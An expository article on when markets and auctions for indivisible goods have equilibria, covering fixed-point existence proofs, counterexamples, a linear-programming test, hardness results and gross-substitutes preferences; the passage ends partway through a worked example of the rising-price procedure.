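# Equilibrium with indivisible goods: how jumps in allocation break existence proofs, and how smoothing repairs them

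## What market and auction equilibrium mean, and what the existence proofs assume

An indivisible good is one that people can hold only in whole units, such as a house, a radio licence or an advertising slot on a web page. These goods are sold in markets, where buyers see prices and choose what to buy, and in auctions, where buyers submit bids and a rule determines the winners and payments. In both settings, an equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by acting differently, given the prices or everyone else's actions. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on assumptions about the goods and the participants.

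Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, dates the first general mathematical analysis of market equilibrium to Léon Walras in 1874 and the first existence proof to Abraham Wald in the 1930s. Much more general proofs followed in the 1950s. Such proofs matter because anybody who uses the competitive model to describe reality presupposes that its equations are consistent with each other (Arrow and Debreu, *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, 1954). With indivisible goods, existence also matters in practice because the rules of some prominent auction formats rely on clearing prices (Jagadeesan and Teytelboym, *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods*, 2024).

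### Markets with given prices

Suppose a buyer can hold a bundle x, which is a list of quantities of goods, together with some money. Under quasilinear utility the buyer's payoff is the value of the goods received, V(x), minus the money paid. At prices p the bundle costs p·x (each price times its quantity, summed), so the payoff is V(x) − p·x. The buyer is a price-taker, meaning that they treat p as fixed whatever they do. Their demand set is

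D(p) = the set of all bundles x that maximise V(x) − p·x.

Demand at a given price is a set because the buyer may be indifferent between quantities. For example, a buyer might value each of the first ten litres of milk at $1 and any more at nothing. The buyer then wants exactly ten litres at any positive price below $1, and none at any price above $1. At exactly $1, every quantity from zero to ten is equally good, so D(1) is the interval [0, 10].

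A competitive equilibrium consists of prices p and an allocation, one bundle xʲ for each buyer j, such that every xʲ lies in that buyer's demand set and the bundles add up to the supply. If a shop has four litres and our milk drinker is the only customer, the equilibrium price is $1 and the customer takes four litres. At that price, the customer would be just as happy with three litres or nine. The definition doesn't require buyers to strictly prefer their assigned bundles, and existence proofs routinely rely on this.

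Arrow and Debreu work with a fuller economy, in which people earn incomes and firms produce. In their equilibrium, each firm maximises profit at the going prices, and each consumer maximises utility among the bundles they can afford. Prices are non-negative and not all zero. No good is in excess demand, and any good in excess supply, such as air, has a price of zero. Only relative prices matter, so Arrow and Debreu scale prices to sum to 1. The possible price lists then form a simplex, which is a line segment with two goods and a triangle with three.

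### Auctions as games

Someone bidding for the only painting in an auction cannot sensibly treat its price as given, so the auction should be modelled as a game. Each player i has a set of strategies and a payoff uᵢ(s) that depends on the profile s of everyone's strategies. Player i's best-reply set Bᵢ(s₋ᵢ) contains every strategy that gives i the highest payoff against s₋ᵢ, the strategies of everyone else. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's strategy belongs to their best-reply set, so nobody gains by deviating alone. It is pure if the players use definite strategies and mixed if they randomise.

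In a sealed-bid auction of one item, each bidder submits a bid without seeing the other bids. The allocation rule is the function from bids to who receives what. It normally awards the item to the highest bidder, using a tie-breaking rule such as a coin toss if the highest bids are equal. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. Losers pay nothing in either.

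Bidders usually know their own value for the item but not anyone else's, so a strategy is a function that gives a bid for every value the bidder might have. Ex post utility is a bidder's payoff once all the bids are known, and interim utility is the expected payoff for a bidder who knows only their own value. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player knows their own private information and the distribution of the others', and maximises interim utility.

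Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, uses a standard first-price example with two risk-neutral bidders, whose values are independent and uniform on [1, 3], and who may bid any number from 0 to 4. If a rival with value w bids (w + 1)/2, a bid b between 1 and 2 wins when w < 2b − 1, which happens with probability b − 1. A bidder with value v then has interim utility (v − b)(b − 1), which is largest at b = (v + 1)/2, and bids outside that range do no better. Since this is the same formula the rival uses, it is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for both bidders to follow it. A bidder with value 2 bids 1.5, wins half the time and expects to gain 0.25. Under second-price payment, bidding one's true value is a best reply whatever the rival does, because the bid affects whether one wins but not the price one pays. If both bid their true values, the bidder with value 2 again wins half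 the time, pays 1.5 on average when they win, and expects to gain 0.25.

Most auctions of practical interest cannot be solved in a few lines of algebra like this. For these auctions, we want a theorem that an equilibrium exists even though nobody can write it down.

### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. Brouwer's theorem gives conditions under which there must be one:

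If D is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space and f is a continuous function from D to D, then x = f(x) for some x in D.

A compact set is bounded and contains its own boundary. D is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays in D. In one dimension, D is an interval, say [0, 1]. The graph of f then starts on the left edge of the unit square, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Since the graph has no breaks, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and f has a fixed point there because f(x) = x on the diagonal.

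Without the conditions on D, the graph of f can avoid the diagonal. On the whole number line, which is unbounded, f(x) = x + 1 moves every point to the right. On the interval from 0 to 1 with the endpoint 0 removed, f(x) = x/2 moves every point towards the missing 0. If D consists of two pieces, [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1], then f(x) = 1 − x swaps them, and its graph could cross the diagonal only at 1/2, which is in the gap.

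Brouwer's theorem covers functions with one value at each point, whereas demand and best replies are in general sets. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended it to correspondences, which assign to each point x a set φ(x). A fixed point is now a point that belongs to its own set:

If D is nonempty, compact and convex, and φ has a closed graph and maps each x in D to a nonempty convex subset of D, then some x* in D satisfies x* ∈ φ(x*).

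The graph of φ is closed if y is in φ(x) whenever xₙ → x, yₙ → y, and yₙ is in φ(xₙ) for every n. Roughly, a choice that stays acceptable up to a limit is still acceptable at the limit.

In the unit square, draw φ as a flat line at height 1 for x below 1/2 and a flat line at height 0 for x above 1/2. Neither line touches the diagonal, so a fixed point can only occur at x = 1/2. Suppose first that φ(1/2) contains only 0. Every set is then convex, but the graph is not closed, because the upper line runs up to the point (1/2, 1) and that point is missing. There is no fixed point. Adding the missing point, so that φ(1/2) = {0, 1}, closes the graph, but this set is not convex, and there is still no fixed point because it does not contain 1/2. Filling in the whole vertical segment, so that φ(1/2) = [0, 1], satisfies both conditions, and the graph now crosses the diagonal at x = 1/2. The milk drinker's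 demand has this shape, a sudden drop with the vertical part filled in.

The values must also be nonempty. If φ(x) is {1} for x ≤ 1/3, {0} for x ≥ 2/3, and empty in between, the graph is closed but φ has no fixed point.

Kakutani's proof uses convexity only in its last step. He cuts the domain into small simplices (in one dimension, short intervals), picks one point of φ(x) at each corner x, and interpolates linearly between the picks. The result is a continuous function, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Finer and finer cuts give a sequence of fixed points, and some subsequence converges to a limit x₀. The picks at the surrounding corners also converge along a further subsequence, and their limits are in φ(x₀) because φ has a closed graph. x₀ is a weighted average of these limits. Since φ(x₀) is convex, it contains every weighted average of its points, so x₀ is in φ(x₀).

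If we drop convexity, everything before that last step still holds. The proof then gives a point x₀ in the convex hull of φ(x₀), the set of all weighted averages of its points, but not necessarily in φ(x₀) itself. In the square with φ(1/2) = {0, 1}, the continuous approximations cross the diagonal ever closer to 1/2, which is the average of the permitted values 0 and 1 but is not itself permitted.

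### Using a fixed point to find prices

Debreu's lecture has the shortest version of the market proof. Let F(p) be excess demand at prices p, meaning total demand minus total supply, with one entry per good. Consumers spend exactly what they have, so the total value of excess demand, p·F(p), is always zero. This is Walras' law. The proof then introduces a price-setter who reacts to F(p) by choosing new prices that maximize the value of that excess demand, which means putting all the weight on the goods in greatest excess demand. The set of such prices is convex, and the map from p to this set has a closed graph when F is continuous. Debreu adds a rule for the edge of the simplex, where some price is zero, and assumes that excess demand grows without bound near that edge.

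Kakutani's theorem then gives a price list p* that the price-setter would choose in response to p* itself, and the rule for the edge ensures that every price in p* is positive. A price-setter who maximises the cost of excess demand makes every price positive only if every good has the same excess demand. By Walras' law, this shared excess demand is zero, so all markets clear.

Demand in this version is a continuous function, and Debreu remarks that Kakutani's theorem is more powerful than this case requires. Proofs need the extra power when choices are sets. For example, a firm with constant returns to scale is indifferent between all scales of production at its break-even price, so its choice is a set of production plans.

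Arrow and Debreu's own proof treats the economy as something close to a game. The players are the consumers, the firms and a fictitious "market participant" who picks prices to maximise the value of excess demand. It is not quite a game in the usual sense, because what a consumer can afford depends on the prices that another player picks. Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, recounts that Arrow and Debreu independently saw the possibility of a general proof on reading John Nash's 1950 existence proof for games, and that these moving budget sets were the first hurdle. Their lemma clears it. An equilibrium exists if

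- every player's set of actions is compact and convex;
- every payoff is continuous in all actions and quasiconcave in the player's own action;
- the actions open to each player form a nonempty convex set that varies continuously with the others' choices and has a closed graph.

A payoff is quasiconcave in one's own action if, for every number t, the set of actions that yield a payoff of at least t is convex. In one dimension, the payoff may rise and then fall, but it may not fall and then rise. Quasiconcavity implies that the set of best actions is convex.

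To apply the lemma, Arrow and Debreu assume convex production sets, which rules out increasing returns to scale. They also assume that utility is continuous and that a consumer who prefers one bundle to another prefers any mixture of the two to the worse one. Consumption and production have no built-in upper bound, so the action sets are not compact. Arrow and Debreu therefore show that the feasible plans are bounded and restrict consumption and production to a large cube.

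Arrow and Debreu also need to assume that everyone starts with some of every good to sell, which they themselves call clearly unrealistic. Geanakoplos explains that without this assumption, a person's income and some price can reach zero together, and demand can then jump. Jumps were therefore a threat to existence proofs even when every good was perfectly divisible. Arrow and Debreu's second theorem uses a weaker condition, that each person can supply some kind of productive labour.

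McKenzie had published an existence proof three months earlier, in *On Equilibrium in Graham's Model of World Trade and Other Competitive Systems* (1954). He applied Kakutani's theorem to a model of international trade, using a method general enough for other competitive models. His later paper, *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium* (1981), gives a proof that uses a mapping of social demand and does not assume that preferences are transitive.

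### Using a fixed point to find strategies

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. Each player has finitely many pure strategies and may randomise over them. A strategy profile t "counters" a profile s if each player's strategy in t is a best reply to the other players' strategies in s. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, which makes it a fixed point of the map from s to the set of profiles that counter it, so it is enough to check that this map satisfies Kakutani's conditions.

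Lists of probabilities form a compact convex set. A player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, and the set of best replies is convex. The best-reply graph is closed because payoffs are continuous. If tₙ counters sₙ for every n, then no player has an alternative that beats their part of tₙ against sₙ, and this still holds in the limit.

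A bidder who may name any amount of money has infinitely many pure strategies, so Nash's theorem does not cover most auctions. In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, Glicksberg (1952) extends Kakutani's result to infinite-dimensional spaces, as Ky Fan did at about the same time. Glicksberg covers the compact domain with finitely many small neighbourhoods, applies Kakutani's original theorem to the convex hull of their centres, and takes a limit as the neighbourhoods shrink. He concludes that a game has a mixed equilibrium whenever its strategy sets are compact and its payoffs are continuous.

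There is also a version for pure strategies, which textbooks credit to Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan. It assumes compact convex strategy sets and payoffs that are continuous in the whole profile and quasiconcave in the player's own strategy. In finite dimensions this is the Arrow-Debreu lemma with each player's available actions held fixed. Quasiconcavity makes each player's set of best responses convex, as randomising did in Nash's theorem.

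For auctions with private values, Reny defines a strategy as a rule that assigns a probability distribution over bids to each value. With this definition, the two-bidder auction above has compact convex strategy sets and quasiconcave payoffs, but continuity can fail because payoffs can jump when bids tie.

### The conditions in one place

Jagadeesan and Teytelboym describe the standard convexity conditions for market equilibrium as incompatible with indivisible goods. More generally, indivisibility attacks the conditions on this list:

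- **Convex demand:** every weighted average of bundles in a buyer's demand set is also in the demand set.
- **Closed graph:** when prices or rivals' strategies converge, and the best choices converge with them, the limiting choice is a best choice at the limit.
- **Continuous payoffs:** a small change in anyone's strategy changes each player's payoff only slightly. With compact strategy sets, this ensures that best replies exist and have a closed graph.
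- **Quasiconcavity in one's own strategy:** the strategies that give a player at least a certain payoff form a convex set, so the best replies do too. Mixed strategies have this property automatically.

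## Why a market for indivisible goods may have no clearing prices

Suppose a painting is worth v to a buyer. The buyer wants it at any price below v, doesn't want it at any price above v, and is indifferent at exactly v:

D(p) = {1} if p < v, {0, 1} if p = v, {0} if p > v.

This demand resembles the milk drinker's, except that its graph includes only the two ends of the vertical part. Nobody can buy half a painting, so the demand set at price v is {0, 1}, which is not convex. Kakutani's theorem therefore doesn't apply, although the graph is closed.

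A market for indivisible goods may still clear. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, points out that with one painting and several buyers, any price between the highest and second-highest values works. The buyer with the highest value takes the painting, and everyone else is content without it. If two buyers tie for the highest value v, total demand at price v is {0, 1, 2}, which contains the supply of 1. A market for identical copies of a good also clears when each buyer wants at most one. Total demand at any price is then a run of consecutive whole numbers, because some buyers definitely want a copy and any number of the indifferent ones may join them. This set contains every whole number in its convex hull, so it contains the whole-number supply whenever the hull does, even though the set itself isn't convex.

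A market for indivisible goods may have no clearing price if total demand skips a whole number as the price changes. Suppose a buyer values two concert seats at $100 and a single seat at nothing. The buyer wants two seats if the price is below $50 each and none if it is above $50. At exactly $50, the demand set is {0, 2}. If only one seat is for sale, no price clears the market. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym relate this case to increasing returns to scale, since the second seat adds more value than the first.

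### Budgets and worthless leftover money

The painting's buyer is indifferent at price v because the money is worth as much to them as the painting. Some markets use an artificial currency that has no value outside the market, for example to assign courses to students or donated food to food banks. A buyer in such a market buys the best bundle that fits their budget and doesn't care how much currency is left over.

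Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2017), in *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets*, give the smallest example of what can go wrong. There is one good, and two buyers each have a budget of 1/2. Each buyer's demand is

D(p) = {1} if p ≤ 1/2, {0} if p > 1/2.

Total demand is 2 at prices up to 1/2 and 0 at higher prices, so it never equals the supply of 1. Demand doesn't have a closed graph, although every demand set is a single point and therefore convex. At prices of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, the best affordable choice is to buy nothing. At the limit of 1/2, the buyer can afford the good, and buying nothing is no longer a best choice. Arrow and Debreu's lemma requires the set of available actions to vary continuously, but here it shrinks from {0, 1} to {0} as soon as the price passes 1/2. If the buyers could split the good, each would buy 1/(2p) at prices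 p of at least 1/2, and the market would clear at a price of 1, with each buyer getting half.

This failure can occur even when no buyer wants more than one good. *The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (Baldwin, Edhan and colleagues, 2020) credits the general point to a 1977 paper by Andreu Mas-Colell. It rules out the failure by assuming that every buyer needs some money above the minimum they can hold. The failure also does not arise when buyers are quasilinear and have no borrowing limit.

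The problem with equal budgets can disappear when the budgets differ slightly. With budgets of 1/2 + ε and 1/2, a price of 1/2 + ε clears the market, because only the richer buyer can pay it. Babaioff and colleagues prove that clearing prices exist for two buyers and any number of goods if values are additive (a bundle is worth the sum of its parts) and the budgets are unequal but close enough to equal. Their companion paper, *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019), shows that this can fail for two buyers and five goods when values are not additive. *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (2026) deals with the same jump at the budget threshold by adding a random shock to each price. Demand then varies continuously with the posted price, and Kakutani's theorem applies again.

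### An apple and a banana

With quasilinear buyers, the graph of demand is always closed, so any failure must come from the missing convexity. The standard example has two goods, and Jagadeesan and Teytelboym credit it to Henry's *Indivisibilités dans une économie d'échanges* (1970) and to a 1982 paper on job matching by Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford. A seller has one apple and one banana. Lex values the pair at 1 and a single fruit at 0. Vincent values either fruit at 1 and the pair also at 1.

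Let a and b be the prices of the apple and the banana. There are four ways to hand out the fruit:

- **Lex gets both.** Lex is willing to pay only if a + b ≤ 1. Vincent is content with nothing only if a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, which makes the sum at least 2.
- **Vincent gets both.** The second fruit adds nothing for Vincent, so he would give one back unless a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0. At those prices Lex wants the pair.
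- **Lex gets the apple and Vincent the banana.** An apple alone is worthless to Lex, so a ≤ 0. Lex would add the banana unless b ≥ 1. At those prices Vincent would rather have the apple.
- **Lex gets the banana and Vincent the apple.** The same argument applies with the fruits exchanged.

No prices work for any of the four allocations. Some definitions of equilibrium allow a good to stay unsold if its price is zero, but this doesn't help, because giving the free fruit to either buyer would make nobody worse off and would lead back to one of the four cases.

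Now consider prices of 1/2 each. The pair costs Lex exactly what it is worth, so Lex's demand set is {(0,0), (1,1)}, writing apples first. Vincent gains 1/2 from either fruit and nothing from both, so his is {(1,0), (0,1)}. Adding one bundle from each set gives total demand:

{(1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,2)}.

Supply is (1,1), which lies halfway between (1,0) and (1,2), and also halfway between (0,1) and (2,1), but is not one of those four points. Baldwin and colleagues use Paul Milgrom and Bruno Strulovici's term "pseudo-equilibrium" for prices like these, where supply lies in the convex hull of total demand but may not lie in total demand itself. Without convexity, Kakutani's argument still leads to a point in the convex hull, which in a market means a pseudo-equilibrium. The equal-budgets market doesn't even have a pseudo-equilibrium, because its total demand is a single number at every price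 and that number is never 1.

Clearing prices can also fail to exist when the two values differ. Let the pair be worth L to Lex and a single fruit V to Vincent, with both numbers positive. If Lex gets both fruits, we need a + b ≤ L, a ≥ V and b ≥ V, which is possible only if L ≥ 2V. The other three allocations fail for the same reasons as before. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when L ≥ 2V, and pricing each fruit at V then clears the market. Vincent can use only one fruit, but both prices must be high enough that he is willing to buy neither, so Lex must pay at least 2V for the pair. Roughgarden's version of the example has L = 3 and V = 2, so no equilibrium exists because L is less than 2V = 4.

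The market also fails when L is tiny. Suppose the pair is worth one cent to Lex and a single fruit is worth $1 to Vincent. Vincent should have one of the fruits. Nobody will pay for the other, so it has to be free. Vincent then wants the free one, so his own fruit has to be free as well. But when both are free, Lex wants the pair.

### The linear-programming test

A large market has too many possible allocations to check one at a time. Bikhchandani and Mamer (1997) give a general test in *Competitive Equilibrium in an Exchange Economy with Indivisibilities*. The test compares the highest total value possible when goods must stay whole with the highest possible when buyers can hold shares of bundles. A half share of a bundle uses up half of each good in it and yields half the bundle's value.

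Let vᵢ(S) be the value of bundle S to buyer i, and let xᵢₛ be the buyer's share of that bundle. The linear program is to maximise

Σᵢ Σₛ vᵢ(S) xᵢₛ

subject to three constraints:

- the shares are non-negative;
- each buyer's shares add up to 1, counting the share of the empty bundle;
- the shares of all the bundles that contain a given good add up to at most 1, taken over all buyers.

An ordinary allocation is a solution in which every share is 0 or 1. By the theorem, clearing prices exist if and only if the best ordinary allocation has the same total value as the best solution with fractional shares.

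In the fruit market with L = V = 1, every ordinary allocation has a total value of 1. With shares, Lex can take a half share of the pair, worth 1/2, while Vincent takes a half share of the apple alone and a half share of the banana alone, worth 1/2 each. This uses exactly one apple and one banana and has a total value of 1.5. Since this is more than 1, there are no clearing prices.

The proof rests on an upper bound. Take any non-negative prices p, and let uᵢ(p) be the highest payoff that buyer i can get from a bundle at those prices. Define

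W(p) = Σⱼ pⱼ + Σᵢ uᵢ(p),

the sum of all the prices and all the best payoffs. The value that a buyer receives equals the buyer's payoff plus what the buyer pays. With shares, the payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from several bundles, so it is at most uᵢ(p). The payments for good j come to at most pⱼ, because the buyers use at most one unit of it. Hence no solution, fractional or not, has a total value above W(p). In the fruit market, prices of 1/2 give W = 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1.5, so 1.5 really is the best possible total with shares.

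*If clearing prices exist, splitting goods doesn't raise total value.* In an equilibrium at prices p, every buyer gets a payoff of uᵢ(p) and every good sells at its price. The total value of the allocation is therefore W(p), and no fractional solution can exceed W(p). An equilibrium allocation thus has the highest possible total value, which is the first welfare theorem for these markets.

*If splitting doesn't help, clearing prices exist.* By the duality theorem of linear programming, the minimum of W(p) over non-negative prices equals the best total with shares. Let p* be prices that minimize W, and suppose that some ordinary allocation achieves the best total with shares. Its value is then W(p*), so the bound holds with equality. Every buyer must therefore get a payoff of uᵢ(p*), and any unsold good must have a price of zero. Giving away any unsold goods completes the equilibrium.

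Roughgarden presents this argument using the complementary slackness conditions of linear programming. *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (2019) derives the test as a corollary of a result about a wider class of allocation problems. The link between equilibrium and linear programming is older than the test. For that link, *Minimal Regret Walras Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets* (2025) cites a 1971 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik.

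Divisible goods with concave values always pass an equivalent test. A buyer with shares of several bundles can swap them for a single bundle that contains the average quantity of each good, and concavity makes this bundle worth at least as much. Fractional shares therefore never beat an ordinary allocation. *Tropical Analysis* (2023) likewise notes that concave utility guarantees equilibrium for divisible goods but not for indivisible ones. With indivisible goods, the average bundle may not exist. For example, the average of Vincent's two choices is half an apple and half a banana, which he cannot buy.

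The prices p* from the proof exist in every market of this kind, whether or not it clears. The best fractional solution uses only bundles from the buyers' demand sets at p*, so supply is a weighted average of total demands, with any free leftovers given away, which makes p* a pseudo-equilibrium. If some ordinary allocation achieves the same total value, it forms an equilibrium with any choice of p*. Baldwin and colleagues, again citing Milgrom and Strulovici, state the general result that if a market has an equilibrium, then every pseudo-equilibrium price list supports one. Checking one pseudo-equilibrium is therefore enough to tell whether a market has an equilibrium. In the fruit market, (1,1) isn't in total demand at the pseudo-equilibrium prices of 1/2, so no prices clear the market.

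Baldwin and colleagues use a less symmetric version of the example. One buyer values the pair at 5. The other can use only one good, and values the first at 4 and the second at 3. The best ordinary allocation gives the pair to the first buyer, for a total of 5. Giving the first buyer a half share of the pair and the second buyer a half share of each good yields 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 6. No other division does better, because at prices of 3 and 2 the first buyer's best payoff is 0 and the second's is 1, so W = 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 6. Since 6 exceeds 5, this market has no clearing prices either.

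### Three buyers who want different pairs

Lex sees the fruits as complements, which are worth more together than apart, while Vincent sees them as substitutes. When there are only two goods and no buyer wants more than one unit of either, this disagreement is why clearing prices can fail to exist. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym note that an equilibrium always exists in this case if all buyers see the goods as complements, or all see them as substitutes.

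With three goods, complements can be enough to destroy equilibrium. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym attribute this finding to Bikhchandani and Mamer, and illustrate it by adding a coconut. One unit of each fruit is for sale, and each of three buyers values one particular pair at 3:

- buyer 1 wants the apple and the banana;
- buyer 2 wants the banana and the coconut;
- buyer 3 wants the apple and the coconut.

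Anything less than the full pair is worthless to them. Any two pairs have a fruit in common, so only one buyer can be satisfied and the best ordinary total is 3. With shares, each buyer can take a half share of their pair. Two buyers want each fruit, so this uses one unit of each fruit, and the total is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. This is the maximum, because at prices of 1.5 per fruit every pair costs exactly 3, every best payoff is 0, and W is 4.5. Since 4.5 exceeds 3, no clearing prices exist.

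At prices of 1.5, each buyer is willing to take either nothing or a pair of fruits, so the total number demanded is always even. The supply is three fruits, (1,1,1), so no combination of the buyers' choices adds up to it, even though it is the average of (0,0,0), where nobody buys, and (2,2,2), where everybody does.

The first welfare theorem implies that one buyer must get their pair, say buyer 1, who pays at most 3 for the apple and banana together. The coconut is useless on its own, so its price is zero. Buyer 2 can then complete a pair by paying only for the banana, and is content without it only if the banana costs at least 3. Likewise, the apple must cost at least 3 for buyer 3 to be content without it. The apple and banana therefore cost at least 6 together, which is more than buyer 1 will pay.

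Whether clearing prices exist depends on which combinations the buyers want. Suppose buyer 3 instead values only the full set of three fruits, again at 3. The market now clears with the banana priced at 3 and the other two fruits at zero, because every buyer needs the banana and gains nothing by paying 3 for it. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym's condition of bundle consistency, which the next section explains, distinguishes the two cases.

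### How hard it is to decide whether clearing prices exist

The test determines whether clearing prices exist through a computation that can be very large. With m goods there are 2ᵐ bundles, and finding the best ordinary allocation can take a long time even when buyers want only small bundles. Many of the results below concern NP-hardness. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also provide one for each of a large family of problems for which none is known.

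*Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* (Deligkas, Melissourgos and Spirakis, 2020) classifies markets by k, the largest number of goods in a bundle that matter to a buyer. For a fixed k, the linear program for the prices is small, so the hard part is finding the best allocation.

With k = 1, clearing prices always exist and a polynomial-time algorithm finds them. With k = 2, the difficulty depends on the form of the buyers' values. The problem is still easy if each buyer wants one particular pair, which may differ from buyer to buyer. We can represent each good as a dot and each wanted pair as a line between two dots, labelled with the buyer's value. The best allocation is then the set of lines with the highest total value in which no two lines share a dot, and fast algorithms can find it. The three fruit buyers form a triangle, where any two lines share a dot. If each buyer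 instead wants one particular set of three goods, the problem becomes NP-hard.

Deligkas and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for k = 2 if a buyer has several lists of values and uses whichever makes the bundle worth the most. Their proof starts from a matching problem that can be described with n concerts, n halls and n conductors. Each concert has up to three acceptable combinations of a hall and a conductor, and the problem is to decide whether all the concerts can take place at once. In the corresponding market, the concerts are buyers and the halls and conductors are goods. A buyer values either half of an acceptable combination at 1 and the whole at 2, and only the best combination counts. The total value can reach 2n exactly when all the concerts can take place at once.

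This shows that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, and Deligkas and colleagues infer that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is hard too. The linear-programming test justifies this inference. With k = 2, a computer can find the best total with shares in polynomial time. If that total is below 2n, some concert has to be cancelled. If it equals 2n, clearing prices exist exactly when an ordinary allocation also reaches 2n. Anyone who could decide existence quickly could therefore solve the concert problem quickly.

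For k = 3, the problem is NP-hard even if all buyers are identical and each values a bundle at the sum of its goods' values, up to a cap. Deligkas and colleagues left open the case of capped values with k = 2.

Computational difficulty can be evidence that equilibria are missing. Roughgarden describes a theorem that he proved with Inbal Talgam-Cohen. If every market in some class of buyers' values had clearing prices, the highest total value achievable without shares would always equal the highest achievable with them. The ellipsoid method can compute the total with shares in polynomial time, provided a subroutine supplies a single buyer's best bundle at any given prices. Finding the best allocation would therefore be no harder than finding one buyer's best bundle. Whenever it is harder, some market in the class has no equilibrium.

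For example, suppose buyers have capped additive values, and the values and caps are whole numbers of moderate size. Finding one buyer's best bundle then takes polynomial time, but finding the best allocation is NP-hard. So some markets of this kind have no clearing prices, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. The argument doesn't construct such a market, though Roughgarden remarks that a proof of NP-hardness usually suggests where to look for one.

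When buyers in a matching market have budgets, an equilibrium may not exist, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find one or determine that there is none (*Competitive Equilibria in Matching Markets with Budgets*, 2010). Brânzei, Hosseini and Miltersen (2015), in *Characterization and Computation of Equilibria for Indivisible Goods*, study buyers who have equal budgets of artificial currency and must spend their whole budget. If values are additive, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard. Even checking proposed prices and bundles is hard, because it requires verifying that no buyer could afford a better bundle.

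If each buyer instead wants one particular set of goods and nothing less, Brânzei and colleagues find that an equilibrium exists exactly when there are at least as many goods as buyers and no two buyers want the same single good and nothing else. The market with one good and two equal budgets fails both conditions. The three buyers who want different pairs satisfy them, so their market clears if they are given equal budgets of worthless currency. Each fruit costs one full budget, and each buyer takes one. A single fruit is useless to them, but no buyer can afford the pair they want.

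## Preferences that guarantee clearing prices despite indivisibility

The linear-programming test covers one market at a time and requires every buyer's value for every bundle. An auction designer usually knows much less, and wants a restriction on preferences that guarantees clearing prices for any buyers who satisfy it. The best-known restriction is gross substitutes. Kelso and Crawford (1982), in *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes*, used it to prove that equilibrium exists in a labour market where firms hire workers at individual salaries. The same argument applies to buyers, goods and prices.

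### Gross substitutes

A buyer has gross substitutes preferences if a rise in some prices never makes them drop a good whose own price stayed the same. More exactly, for any price lists p and q with q ≥ p and any bundle A in D(p), some bundle in D(q) contains every good in A whose price is the same in both lists.

Vincent, who can use only one fruit, satisfies this condition. Lex, who values an apple and a banana at $1 together and at nothing separately, does not. Lex buys both at 40 cents each, but if the apple's price rises to 80 cents, Lex also stops buying the banana, even though it still costs 40 cents.

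*Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes* (Gul and Stacchetti, 1999) lists several kinds of buyers whose preferences satisfy the condition. They include unit-demand buyers (who can use at most one good), buyers with additive values, and buyers with additive values who can use at most k goods.

Gross substitutes implies diminishing returns, meaning that a good adds less value the more the buyer already has. The converse is false. Suppose a buyer values an apple at $4, a banana at $4 and a coconut at $8, but never values a bundle at more than $8. When the apple and banana cost $2 each and the coconut $5, the buyer takes the apple and banana and gains $4. If the apple rises to $4, the buyer takes only the coconut and gains $3. The buyer drops the banana although its price didn't change, which violates gross substitutes.

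For buyers who never lose value from having more goods, Gul and Stacchetti prove that gross substitutes is equivalent to a "single improvement" property: at any prices, a buyer whose bundle isn't optimal can gain by dropping one good, adding one good, or doing both. The capped buyer's preferences lack this property. After the apple's price has risen to $4, the apple and banana together yield a gain of $2, and no such change yields more. The coconut alone would, but switching to it requires dropping two goods and adding one.

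A concave function has a similar property, since any point that is best among its neighbours is best overall. *A Note on Kelso and Crawford's Gross Substitutes Condition* proves that gross substitutes is equivalent to a discrete form of concavity called M♮-concavity. Concave values guarantee equilibrium when goods are divisible, and this stronger form of concavity guarantees it when they are indivisible.

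### The rising-price procedure

Kelso and Crawford's proof uses a procedure in which buyers make offers and prices only go up. With one seller of several goods, it works as follows:

1. Each buyer has a personal price for each good, which starts at zero.
2. Each buyer picks a best bundle at their personal prices and offers those prices for the goods in it. Offers that the seller has not rejected must stand.
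3. For each good, the seller holds on to the highest offer and rejects the others. If offers tie, the seller keeps the one already held, or draws lots if there is none.
4. After a rejection, that buyer's personal price for that good rises by a fixed step.
5. The procedure repeats from step 2 until the seller rejects nothing.

Suppose Ana values an apple at $3, a banana at $3 and the pair at $4.50. Ben can use only one fruit, and values an apple at $4 and a banana at $1. With steps of $1, the procedure takes four rounds:

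| Round | Ana's offers | Ben's offer | The seller rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 for the apple, $0 for the banana | $0 for the apple | Ben's offer, by lot |
| 2 | $0 for the apple, $0 for the banana | $1 for the apple | Ana's offer for the apple |
| 3 | $1 for the apple, $0 for the banana | $1 for the apple | Ana's offer for the apple |
| 4 | $0 for the banana | $1 for the apple | nothing |

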